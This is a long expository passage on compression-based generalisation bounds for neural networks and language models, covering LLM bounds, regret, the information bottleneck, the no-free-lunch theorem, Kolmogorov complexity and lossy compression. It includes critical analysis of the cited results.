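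In 2018, Arora and colleagues proved an early bound based on compressing trained networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) lists it among bounds that are vacuous even for fairly small networks. Zhou and colleagues in 2019 and Lotfi and colleagues in 2022 obtained non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers by compressing the networks much more. They had to change the training procedure heavily, so the bounds apply to networks trained to have good bounds.

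Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) did the same for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. A network's random initial weights take almost no bits to send, because the receiver can regenerate them from a random seed, so the file needs to encode only the changes made by training. They wrote the change to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, two thin tables of width 4 hold 8,000 numbers instead of a million. A fixed random projection generated the numbers in the thin tables from a much shorter list, and training adjusted only that list. They then rounded the list and compressed it with arithmetic coding. A shorter list makes the file smaller but raises the training loss, so they chose the length that gave the lowest sum of the two.

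The examples in this bound are whole documents, because the words within a document depend on one another. That makes the sample small. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. The compression needed for a non-vacuous bound severely degrades the model, and the models with the best document-level bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

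### Counting tokens instead of documents

By a rough calculation, counting tokens instead of documents as the examples would cut the penalty for GPT-2 small about thirtyfold. This OpenAI model from 2019 has 124 million weights, which take 496 million bits at 4 bits per weight. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for its bounds, has about 9 billion tokens. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of the model's probability goes to uniform guessing, which caps the loss. The penalty is then about 82 bits per token if the examples are documents and 2.6 bits if they are tokens, while random guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

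*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a data point, even though tokens aren't independent. For a fixed model, it compares the loss on each token of the training text with the average loss if the source drew that token again after the same preceding text. The difference is zero on average, whatever came before, so the differences largely cancel over billions of tokens. Their running sum is a martingale, and a standard inequality for martingales replaces the assumption of independence.

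With so many more examples, moderate compression is enough. The researchers could use copies of models that others had already trained, with the weights coarsely rounded, to 2 bits each for the LLaMA2 models below.

| Model | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Guaranteed share of wrong next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 8.50 | 79.2% |
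| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| Guessing, GPT-2 vocabulary | 15.62 | 99.99% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing, LLaMA2 vocabulary | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The guarantee covers new next tokens after contexts from the text used for the bound, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a good bound still requires generalisation, because the next token is often uncertain, for instance at the start of a sentence, and a model that only repeated what it had seen would predict newly sampled tokens badly. The restriction hardly matters in antibody design, because biologists start from a known sequence and change parts of it, so the training contexts are the ones they care about. A model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences had a bound of 1.62 bits,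 compared with 4.86 for guessing.

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text the LLaMA2 models were trained on. The bounds use Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, and are valid whether or not the models were trained on it. If they weren't, the bounds are looser than necessary, because an ordinary test on Amber would give a tighter guarantee with no penalty for model size.

In the table, larger GPT-2 models also have worse bounds, even though they do better on other language tasks. LLaMA2-70B has a worse bound than LLaMA2-7B because it has ten times as many weights. This makes its penalty about $\sqrt{10} = 3.2$ times as large, which outweighs its lower training loss. Lotfi and colleagues report a 97.9% correlation between accuracy on other tasks and an estimate of the loss that the bound limits, but that estimate contains no penalty for model size. With the short trained lists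 used in the earlier work, larger models had better bounds. Whether a bound improves with size therefore depends on the compression method, and a bound alone can't explain why larger models predict better.

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether a non-vacuous bound might reflect only simple facts such as word frequencies. They computed bounds for Markov chains, which store how often each token followed each sequence of $k$ tokens, and for compressed GPT-2 models limited to $k$ tokens of context.

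| Tokens of context | GPT-2 bound (bits) | Markov chain bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | not computed |

The Markov chain's table grows with every extra token of context, like that of a learner that stores the answers to addition problems. Its bound becomes useless at four tokens, while the GPT-2 bound keeps improving. This is good evidence that GPT-2 has learned regularities that it encodes more compactly than a table of counts can.

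In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues varied the amount of compression directly. They trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell far sooner on the random sequences than on the structured ones. They measured accuracy on the training data, so the experiment shows that rules survive compression better than stored examples do, but not whether compressing a model improves its predictions on new data.

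### Information in a model and the size of its dataset

The penalty in a token-level bound depends on the model's size in bits divided by the number of training tokens. Finzi and colleagues consider language models with 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. This ratio stays the same as the models grow, so there is no reason to expect the older bounds to improve.

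They prove a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Most of the penalty is then proportional to the number of model bits per training token instead of its square root, which is larger when the number is below 1 (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32). In their worked example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight, the loss on fresh tokens exceeds the training loss by at most 2.6 bits per token. The training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and uniform guessing would give 15.6.

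The bound was computed for Pythia, a family of models whose training text and intermediate versions are public, with the weights rounded to 4 bits, and it improved with model size. But only the smaller parts of the penalty improved, because the loss of larger models varied less and rounding their weights did less damage. The two largest parts, which come from the vocabulary size and from mixing in uniform guesses, stayed the same. The comparison excludes the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, because the rounding failed.

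For the large parts to shrink as well, the information in a model would have to grow more slowly than its data. Finzi and colleagues estimate this information by the regret of the training run, the area between the loss curve and its final level. For the Pythia models it is roughly $6 \times 10^5 \sqrt{N}$ bits, where $N$ is the number of weights. When the data grow in proportion to the weights, a hundred times as much data means ten times as much information in the model, so the information per token falls to a tenth. Calculated from a published scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with model size and data, the information grows somewhat faster, by a factor of about 18 for a hundredfold increase in data.

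The regret estimate is an upper limit on the information in a model, and it is loose for the models Finzi and colleagues measured. At a billion weights it gives 19 bits per weight, while the rounded weights take only 4 bits each, and Morris and colleagues found that small language models can store about 3.6. The estimate is loose because regret counts the bits a model loses by learning slowly as well as the bits it keeps. It becomes the better estimate only at 20 to 30 billion weights, which is larger than any of the Pythia models. The slower growth will therefore matter for the generalisation bound only if loss curves keep their shape beyond that point. Finzi and colleagues add that even then the argument wouldn't explain why the loss curve has this shape, and so wouldn't explain why models contain so little information.

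The real gap is also much smaller than any of these penalties. Finzi and colleagues describe it as extremely small for language models trained for only one or a few passes over their data. The bounds prove that compression is sufficient for some generalisation in these models, but they account for only part of the generalisation observed.

### Objections to bounds from compression

These bounds apply to an altered copy of the network, with rounded weights and smoothed predictions. Than and Phan object that nothing in general controls how the copy relates to the original, so a tight bound for the copy doesn't give one for the original. They propose a bound that needs no compression. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions, chosen independently of the training data, and count the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a penalty calculated from these counts.

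The bounds were computed for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, the largest with 645 million weights. They lie between 40% and 56% when the regions are chosen randomly, while the networks' test errors lie between 12% and 30%. If these results held, compression would be unnecessary even for proving that large networks generalise.

But the penalty has no term for the network. In the results for random regions, the bound is the training error plus 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. Consider a lookup table that stores all 1.28 million training images with their labels and gives a wrong answer for any other image. It makes no training errors, so the formula would guarantee an error of at most 36.65%, although its real error is close to 100%. The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data and otherwise assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss. The lookup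 table meets these conditions, so the theorem can't be correct as it stands. The mistake is probably in a step of the proof that treats the trained model as fixed. Once we know the trained model, we can no longer treat the training set as an ordinary random sample, and knowing the lookup table tells us the entire training set.

Than and Phan also report that a measure of how a network's errors are spread over the regions has a correlation of 0.986 with its test error. They calculated this measure for six networks from errors on the ImageNet validation images, so the measure is a reweighted version of the error it is supposed to predict.

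Nagarajan and Kolter raise a deeper objection in their 2019 paper *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. Uniform convergence means that training and test error are close for every hypothesis under consideration at once, and the Occam bound works the same way. They construct problems in which a trained classifier does well on fresh data, yet for each training set there is another, equally typical set on which the resulting classifier is almost always wrong. A bound that has to cover all typical samples is therefore nearly vacuous, even if it considers only classifiers that gradient descent would find.

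Their result is compatible with the non-vacuous bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2, since it concerns particular problems and those bounds apply to compressed copies of the models. But it means that a vacuous bound is weak evidence that a network generalises poorly, because the network may generalise for reasons that this kind of proof can't capture.

### Compressed representations

Other researchers have looked for compression in a network's activations. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied the information bottleneck to deep networks. In this theory, a good representation keeps the information about the label and drops other information about the input. They claimed that networks first fit their labels and then compress their representations, and that this compression makes the networks generalise.

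Saxe and colleagues disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found a compression phase in networks whose activation functions level off at both ends, but not in networks with the more common ReLU activation, which is zero for negative inputs and grows without limit for positive ones. They also found that networks could generalise without a compression phase and could fail to generalise with one.

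The argument from compression to generalisation also has a logical gap, because the original criterion assumes that the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a representation, was fixed before anyone saw the data. Yang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, in which an encoder memorises the training labels and still counts as compressed. Similarly, on the addition table, memorising the answers and learning the rule can give equally compressed representations of the training pairs.

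Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the theory in 2023 by adding a second term, which measures how much information the encoder itself contains about the training data. This term is large for an encoder that stores the answers. Yang and colleagues show that the expected description length of the weights is an upper limit on the term, because the weights determine the encoder. A short description of the weights therefore keeps the term small, so compressed weights can help explain generalisation in a way that compressed representations alone can't.

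Conklin and colleagues found that better-compressed representations correlated with better benchmark results in six families of language models. Their measure has no term for the encoder, so the correlation doesn't show whether a model drops irrelevant detail by following a rule or by looking up an answer.

### Regret across many networks

Yang and colleagues use regret because the information in the weights is hard to measure. They trained 540 image classifiers on samples of 15,000 images from CIFAR10 and computed each network's regret by encoding the labels in up to 40 blocks of growing size. They then compared both regret and the measures that Kawaguchi and colleagues had computed for the same range of settings with the generalisation gap. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means all points lie on a rising straight line.

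| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the representation, given the label (lowest layer value) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Encoder information plus representation information (lowest layer value) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding the encoder term to the representation measure improves it considerably, as the repaired theory predicts. Regret does best, but its lead is smaller in rank correlation with the gap in loss, which is 0.88 for regret and 0.85 for the representation measure averaged over layers. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result for information in the weights to the difficulty of estimating it, so the comparison isn't evidence against the quantity itself.

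The correlations were similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Three of these networks had negative regret. All three were small and had so much weight decay that they classified less than a quarter of their training images correctly. A negative number can't be an upper limit on a description length, and the theory excludes networks that fit their data this badly. On CIFAR-10, the correlations include only networks with a training accuracy above 85%.

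Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from regret, but it is vacuous. In their proof, they treat the $m$ training and $n$ test examples as drawn together and then split at random. The description of the trained network therefore has to include the split, which takes $\log_2 \binom{m+n}{m}$ bits, or about 39,000 bits for the 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100.

Suppose a network gets every training image right and every test image wrong. If the split were random and the errors fixed, the chance that all the errors landed in the test set would be

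$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

The theorem rules out an outcome only if its chance is below

$$\frac{\delta}{2\binom{m+n}{m}} \cdot 2^{-2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]/\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated failure probability and $\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]$ is the expected regret. This threshold is always smaller than the chance above it, even when the regret is zero. The bound therefore allows a test error of 100% for every network. Training errors don't help, because they only make the outcome more likely. The version of the theorem for training with random elements includes the same cost for the split and also allows 100%.

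The evidence from regret rests on its correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap in loss, and part of that correlation follows from the definitions. Per example, regret is the sum of EDL and the gap, so Yang and colleagues' predictor includes the quantity they want to predict. Regret would fail to track the gap only if EDL varied a lot and in a way that masked changes in the gap. Their result is still useful in practice because it estimates the gap without a separate test set. Each block serves as a small test set before the network trains on it. But the result is much weaker evidence that compression causes generalisation than the correlation suggests. Reporting the correlation between EDL alone and the gap would show how much of the 0.92 comes from the shared term.

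The 540 networks are also less varied than their number suggests. They cover 27 combinations of three architectures, three levels of weight decay and three batch sizes, each repeated with different random seeds and samples of images. Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), and found that some of the more than 40 complexity measures they tested failed surprisingly. Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averaging over settings can hide failures even in a study that large. They propose judging a measure by how well it predicts in every setting, including the one where it does worst. Regret has not yet been tested this way, and Yang and colleagues leave transformers and language data for future work.

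### Describing a whole training recipe

One can describe how to obtain a network's weights instead of describing the weights themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this idea to explain a different kind of generalisation, from a repeatedly used validation set to new data. Researchers compare and adjust models on the same validation set, often hundreds of times, so their final choice could easily fit chance features of that set. Yet improvements measured on the original CIFAR10 and ImageNet test images mostly carried over to new images that other researchers collected, although accuracy dropped somewhat.

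Bertran and colleagues suspect that successful training recipes are short. They tested this with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can be started afresh with no memory of earlier work. One agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a training program and received a validation score for each model. A second agent compressed the explorer's best recipe into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. All three were instances of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus.

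If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (an assumed figure), 32 tokens can carry at most about 530 bits, roughly the length assumed for the addition rule. The reproducer gets information about the validation set only from the prompt, so an Occam bound limits how far its model can overfit that set, however many weights the model has. With 95% confidence, the limit is about 20 percentage points for 5,000 validation examples and about 6 for 50,000. These figures treat all prompts as equally likely, and a code that gave sensible recipes shorter codewords would tighten the limits.

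The tasks included classifying images, census records and gene-expression data, modelling language, and generating images. Across eight datasets, the reproducer with a 32-token prompt matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Each checkpoint was a point where the explorer had found a new best model. Reproducers with an empty prompt reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. One language-model recipe with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens the result got much worse, because the prompt left out the batch size and two details of the architecture.

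Bertran and colleagues also limited the explorer's feedback to one bit per model, indicating whether the model was better than the best so far. Explorers with this feedback did at least as well on all eight datasets as those that saw the full score. The positions of the improvements determine the sequence of bits, so with 50 attempts, only about 14 million different sequences can precede the seventh improvement. This amounts to fewer than 24 bits of information from the validation set. For the five classification datasets, the bounds guarantee that validation accuracy is within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points of the true accuracy, which is much tighter than any bound computed from the weights. Validation accuracy differed from accuracy on a separate holdout set by 0 to 1.9 points.

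To test whether the method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Many explorers trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. At each of those 38 checkpoints, reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer. They failed at only 6 of the other 64.

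This experiment is closer to a causal test than the correlations are, because the experimenters induced the overfitting and then saw the reproduction fail. But they changed access to the validation data, and that made the difference rather than the length of the recipe. The instruction "Train on the validation set as well" is very short, but the reproducer couldn't follow it without the data, and including the data in the prompt would have taken far more than 128 tokens. The experiment therefore supports the bound's central assumption, that overfitting needs information about the particular sample, more directly than it supports a preference for short recipes.

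The recipes are short only for a reader who already knows a lot about machine learning. An Occam bound allows this, as long as the reader's knowledge doesn't include the validation set. A language model may have seen parts of a public dataset during its own training, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. They recommend repeating the test on data collected after the language model's training ended.

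The bound also covers only the validation set. The reproducer still has the whole training set and can store any amount of it in the weights. A 32-token recipe could produce a network that memorises every training label, and its validation score would then accurately reflect its poor performance on new data. Short recipes help to explain why researchers can trust a reused benchmark, but not why the networks that score well on it learned rules from their training data.

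## Why the best compressor depends on the tasks expected

Every short description, like the 32-token recipes, depends on what its reader expects, and any one code can shorten only a small fraction of messages by much. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. To shorten one by more than $k$ bits, a code has to replace it with a string of at most $n-k-1$ bits. Only $2^{n-k}-1$ strings are that short, and each can stand for only one message, so a code shortens fewer than one in $2^k$ of the $n$-bit strings by more than $k$ bits. For $k = 10$, that is fewer than one in 1,024. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* describes incompressible strings as patternless, because any pattern would allow a shorter description.

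The answers in a sample of 3,831 table entries can form $2^{26{,}128}$ different lists. In a prefix-free code, at most $2^{500}$ of these lists have a codeword of 500 bits or fewer, a share of at most $2^{-25{,}628}$. The list from the addition table is one of them only if the code describes addition briefly.

A compressor can limit how much it lengthens other files by starting each one with a single bit that marks whether the rest is compressed. A file without a usable pattern then grows by at most one bit.

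### The price of a wrong expectation

Suppose items occur with probabilities $P$, but the sender uses a code made for probabilities $Q$. Item $x$ then takes $\log_2(1/Q(x))$ bits, and the average length splits into two terms:

$$\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)} + \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $P$, the average length under the best possible code. The second is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the quantity from the PAC-Bayes bound, here measured in bits. It is the average number of extra bits per item when the code is designed for $Q$ but the items come from $P$. It is never negative, because $\ln t \le t-1$ implies that the sum of $P(x)\ln(Q(x)/P(x))$ is at most the sum of $Q(x)-P(x)$, which is zero.

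For example, suppose a source produces a common kind of item 90% of the time and a rare kind 10% of the time. The best code uses 0.15 bits for a common item and 3.32 for a rare one, or 0.47 bits on average. The table shows what happens if the sender keeps this code while the shares change.

| Share of the "rare" kind | Best possible code | Code made for 90/10 | Code that assumes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
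| 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 27% | 0.84 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.74 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.0 | 1 |

A small error in the expected shares adds few bits. If the rare kind makes up 20% of the items, the specialised code uses only 0.06 bits per item more than the best code for that share. Above about 27%, it uses more bits than the uncompressed message, and if the shares reverse, it uses three times as many. A code that gave the rare kind a probability of zero couldn't transmit it, and the KL divergence would be infinite.

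The uniform code, which gives every item the same length, has the best worst case. With two kinds of item, it uses 1 bit per item whatever their shares are. Any other code gives one kind a probability below one half, and so uses more than 1 bit per item if only that kind occurs. With $N$ kinds, the uniform code uses $\log_2 N$ bits per item, and any other code has a higher worst case. This is a reason to choose the uniform code when nothing is known about the shares, but it is not evidence that the items are equally frequent.

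Over a long message, a sender can save many bits and still be nearly as safe as with the uniform code. If either kind might be the rare one, the sender can prepare both codes and use one extra bit to announce which one follows. A message of 1,000 items then takes 470 bits, whichever kind is rare. If the shares could be anything, the sender can first transmit the number of rare items, which takes about 10 bits, and then say which arrangement occurred. This takes 474 bits for 100 rare items out of 1,000, the same for 900, and never more than 1,005, which is 5 bits more than the uniform code. But this code uses no regularity in the data except the frequencies, so it would take the full 1,005 bits for a message in which the two kinds alternate.

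### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner that predicts unseen entries also makes an assumption about which tables are likely. David Wolpert proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) that no such assumption helps on average over all possible tables.

The simplest version of the theorem has a finite set of inputs $X$, a finite set of answers $Y$ and an unknown function $f$ that gives each input its correct answer. An algorithm $A$ sees the correct answers for some of the inputs and predicts the rest. Its error is the share of the unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If all functions count equally, every algorithm has the same average error:

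$$\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_{f} \text{error on unseen inputs}(A, f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Y|}.$$

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state that every learner has the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over all functions that agree with the training data. Across these functions, each of the $|Y|$ possible answers to an unseen input occurs equally often, so any prediction is right for exactly one function in $|Y|$. On tables with 113 possible answers, the average error is therefore 112/113, or 99.1%, whether the learner looks for the shortest rule, stores its examples, or always answers 0.

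Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

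The theorem also covers methods that seem like common sense, such as cross-validation, which tests learning algorithms on held-out data and chooses the best. Averaged over all functions, it does no better on unseen inputs than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is difficult to produce actual functions on which anti-cross-validation does better.

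The equality holds when errors are counted as right or wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it may fail for other losses, and it does fail for cross-entropy. If all 113 answers are equally likely at every unseen entry, then by the KL formula only an even spread of probability achieves the minimum of 6.82 bits per entry. A learner that puts 0.99 on one answer uses 13.3 bits on average. Under Wolpert's uniform average, the best learner by cross-entropy is therefore the one that draws no conclusions about unseen entries.

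This is consistent with the Occam bound, which guarantees low error only if a short hypothesis fits the sample. If the answers are random, the chance that any of $2^{500}$ hypotheses fits all 3,831 entries is at most $2^{-25{,}628}$, the same share as in the counting argument. The bound still holds in that case, but it almost never applies because there is almost never a short hypothesis that fits.

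### Is the uniform average a fair test?

The main objection to the theorem is that counting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because every answer to the next question remains equally likely however many examples the learner has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who points out that this is itself a strong bias. A uniform prior over endless sequences of zeros and ones gives probability 1 to sequences that no program can compute, so someone who adopts it is certain in advance that there is no computable rule to find.

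Wolpert argues that showing the real world to be non-uniform doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because the non-uniformity could just as well favour a rival. He doesn't claim that the world is uniform. He also proves that, in the related problem of searching for a function's best value, all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible priors instead of over all functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the uniform average from functions to priors, where Wolpert still has to justify it.

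Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't require averaging. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This seems the right conclusion to draw for compression. It rules out a learner that is best for every task, but doesn't make all learners equal. They add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model supplied by the user, and that learning theory can justify such a method relative to that model.

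### Evidence that real tasks share a bias towards simplicity

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the theorem has little bearing on practice because real tasks are far simpler than random ones and neural networks favour simple solutions too. They begin with their own version of the theorem. Suppose $n$ labels are drawn at random from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ satisfies

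$$\text{average bits per label} \ge \log_2 C - \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2(1/\delta) + c}{n},$$

where $K(p)$ is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. The reasoning is that a good classifier would give a short code for the labels, and random labels almost never have one. For 3,831 random answers, $\delta = 0.01$ and a classifier of 500 bits, the right-hand side is 6.68 bits if we ignore $c$. The classifier can save at most 0.14 of the 6.82 bits per answer, while the rule for addition saves all of them on the real table.

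The inequality can also be used to test whether the labels in real datasets are random. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on image collections and on tables of records from many fields, compressed the networks, and added up the bits for the labels, the weights and the program code. For most datasets, the total was well below the length of the uncompressed labels. This would almost never happen with random labels, so these labels aren't random.

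They then tested whether a network designed for one kind of data also compresses another. They turned records of, for example, advertising clicks and flight delays into small images, with one pixel per column, and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which was false for these images. The classifiers still did well on new records, and a bound calculated from their compressed size accounted for most of their performance.

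The remaining experiments used language models. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic expressions, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$, and measured a sequence's complexity by the shortest expression that produces it. The probability that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. Larger versions of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. GPT-2 models with random weights also preferred simple sequences, so the preference may not come only from training text. These models produced binary sequences with a short repeating pattern far more often than chance would.

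Goldblum and colleagues argue that choosing a suitable learner for each problem can be automated and doesn't require an expert, contrary to what some people conclude from the no-free-lunch theorem. Naming one of 100 million models takes only 27 bits. If a program picks the best of them on 20,000 validation examples, they calculate that the validation error is within 3.4 percentage points of the true error with a probability above 99%, though their formula actually gives 2.4 points. They also combined a small image network with a large one and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination did well both on small datasets, where the small network is better, and on ImageNet, where the large one is better.

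This evidence makes it reasonable to prefer short descriptions on tasks like the ones tested. It doesn't refute Wolpert, who says that earlier replies based on program length assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it. The datasets tested may also be simpler than tasks in general, because people tend to collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find something predictable.

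A shared bias towards simplicity doesn't determine the best code either. The 90/10 source and its reversal are equally simple, but the code for one is very bad for the other. Simplicity helps because a flexible learner needs few bits to find out which simple source it faces, just as the sender needed few bits to announce the code at the start. A learner that has already settled on one source doesn't get this benefit.

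### The choice of reference machine

Program length might seem to offer a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on expectations. The invariance theorem makes this partly true. Let $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ be the Kolmogorov complexities of a string $x$ on two universal machines. Then there is a constant $c$, the same for all strings, such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for machine $V$ that runs on machine $U$. Any program for $V$ also works on $U$ if the interpreter comes first, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a LISP interpreter as an example.

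The constant doesn't grow with the data, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two machines. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that this matters for short strings. For example, any list of 3,831 random answers can be built into a machine that prints the list when given the program "0". If a program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. This machine is also universal, and every other string needs at most one more bit on it than on the ordinary machine, but the random list now has a one-bit program. An interpreter for this machine has to contain the list, so the constant is about 26,000 bits.

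Nobody would choose such a machine without having seen the list. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote a 1965 remark by Kolmogorov that reasonable machines should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be almost the same on any reasonable machine. But hundreds of bits matter for small samples. Suppose the addition rule takes 500 bits on one machine and 800 on another. The Occam bound for 3,831 entries rises from 9.2% to 14.6%. With 100 entries, storing the answers takes 682 bits, which is longer than the rule on the first machine but shorter than the rule on the second. For a gigabyte of text, which is 8 billion bits, a difference of 300 bits is negligible.

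The GPT-3 experiment depends on its choice of language, which contains only addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence. The prime numbers have a short program in most programming languages, but no obvious short expression in this one. For transformers, Shaw and colleagues advise against a code tailored closely to one simulated machine, because step-by-step simulation wastes a transformer's ability to calculate in parallel. For example, a language that includes cosines can describe the method of the network that learned to add with clocks more briefly than a language that has to build cosines from simple operations on bits.

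The prior in Solomonoff's mixture over all programs depends on the machine chosen to run them, and a learner with few examples may not see enough data to overcome a poor choice.

### What a lossy code may throw away

If we expect the wrong tasks, a lossless code only uses extra bits, but a lossy code can discard information needed to answer a later question. No amount of further training on the compressed data can recover that information.

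In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) calculate how much of an input a compressor must keep when the later tasks aren't fully known. They assume we at least know which differences between inputs will never matter. For example, rotating a photograph slightly doesn't change which animal it shows. They treat inputs that differ only in such ways as equivalent, and consider all tasks in which equivalent inputs have the same probabilities for every answer.

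Let $M(X)$ be the name of the group of equivalent inputs to which $X$ belongs, and $H[M(X)]$ its entropy. If the user accepts a loss of up to $\delta$ bits more than necessary on any of the tasks, the number of bits to keep per input is

$$H[M(X)] - \delta,$$

or zero if $\delta$ is larger than the entropy. Naming the group is itself one of the permitted tasks, so no shorter code can serve them all without loss. The name is also sufficient, because none of the tasks depends on anything else about the input.

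Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. Ten flips of a fair coin take 10 bits to record. If no later question depends on the order of the flips, the code only has to keep the number of heads. Some numbers of heads are much more likely than others, so this takes only 2.71 bits on average. If another task is to say whether the first flip was heads, which depends on the order, the code also has to keep the first flip.

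| Questions to serve | What to keep | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any that ignore the order | Number of heads | 2.71 |
| Those, and the result of the first flip | Number of heads and first flip | 3.63 |
| The result of every flip | Everything | 10 |

The additional task requires 0.92 more bits, slightly less than one bit because the number of heads already provides some information about the first flip. For example, if there were three heads, the first flip was heads with a probability of 30%. The best guess from the number of heads alone has an average loss of 0.92 bits, equal to the information missing from the code.

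One extra task can double the information a code must keep. For addition modulo 113, a code needs only the sum, which is half of the information in a pair of numbers. If it must also support subtraction, it needs the difference too, and since the sum and difference together determine both numbers, it can't discard anything. Training a network only on addition doesn't require its later layers to keep the difference, however well the network generalises to new pairs.

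Dubois and colleagues also trained compressors that learn which information to keep. On handwritten digits, they compared three sets of changes to the images. All three leave the digit the same, but each removes more of the other information than the one before. The compressed images took 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits. Naming one of ten equally frequent digits takes 3.3 bits, so the last result is close to the minimum for identifying the digit alone.

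For a more general compressor, they started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions, and added a stage that compresses its representations. An ImageNet photograph took about 1,350 bits, compared with 1.49 million as a JPEG. A classifier that used the compressed representations was right on 76.3% of test images, and a comparable one trained on the original photographs was right on 76.1%. These sizes don't include CLIP itself, which the person compressing the images must already have.

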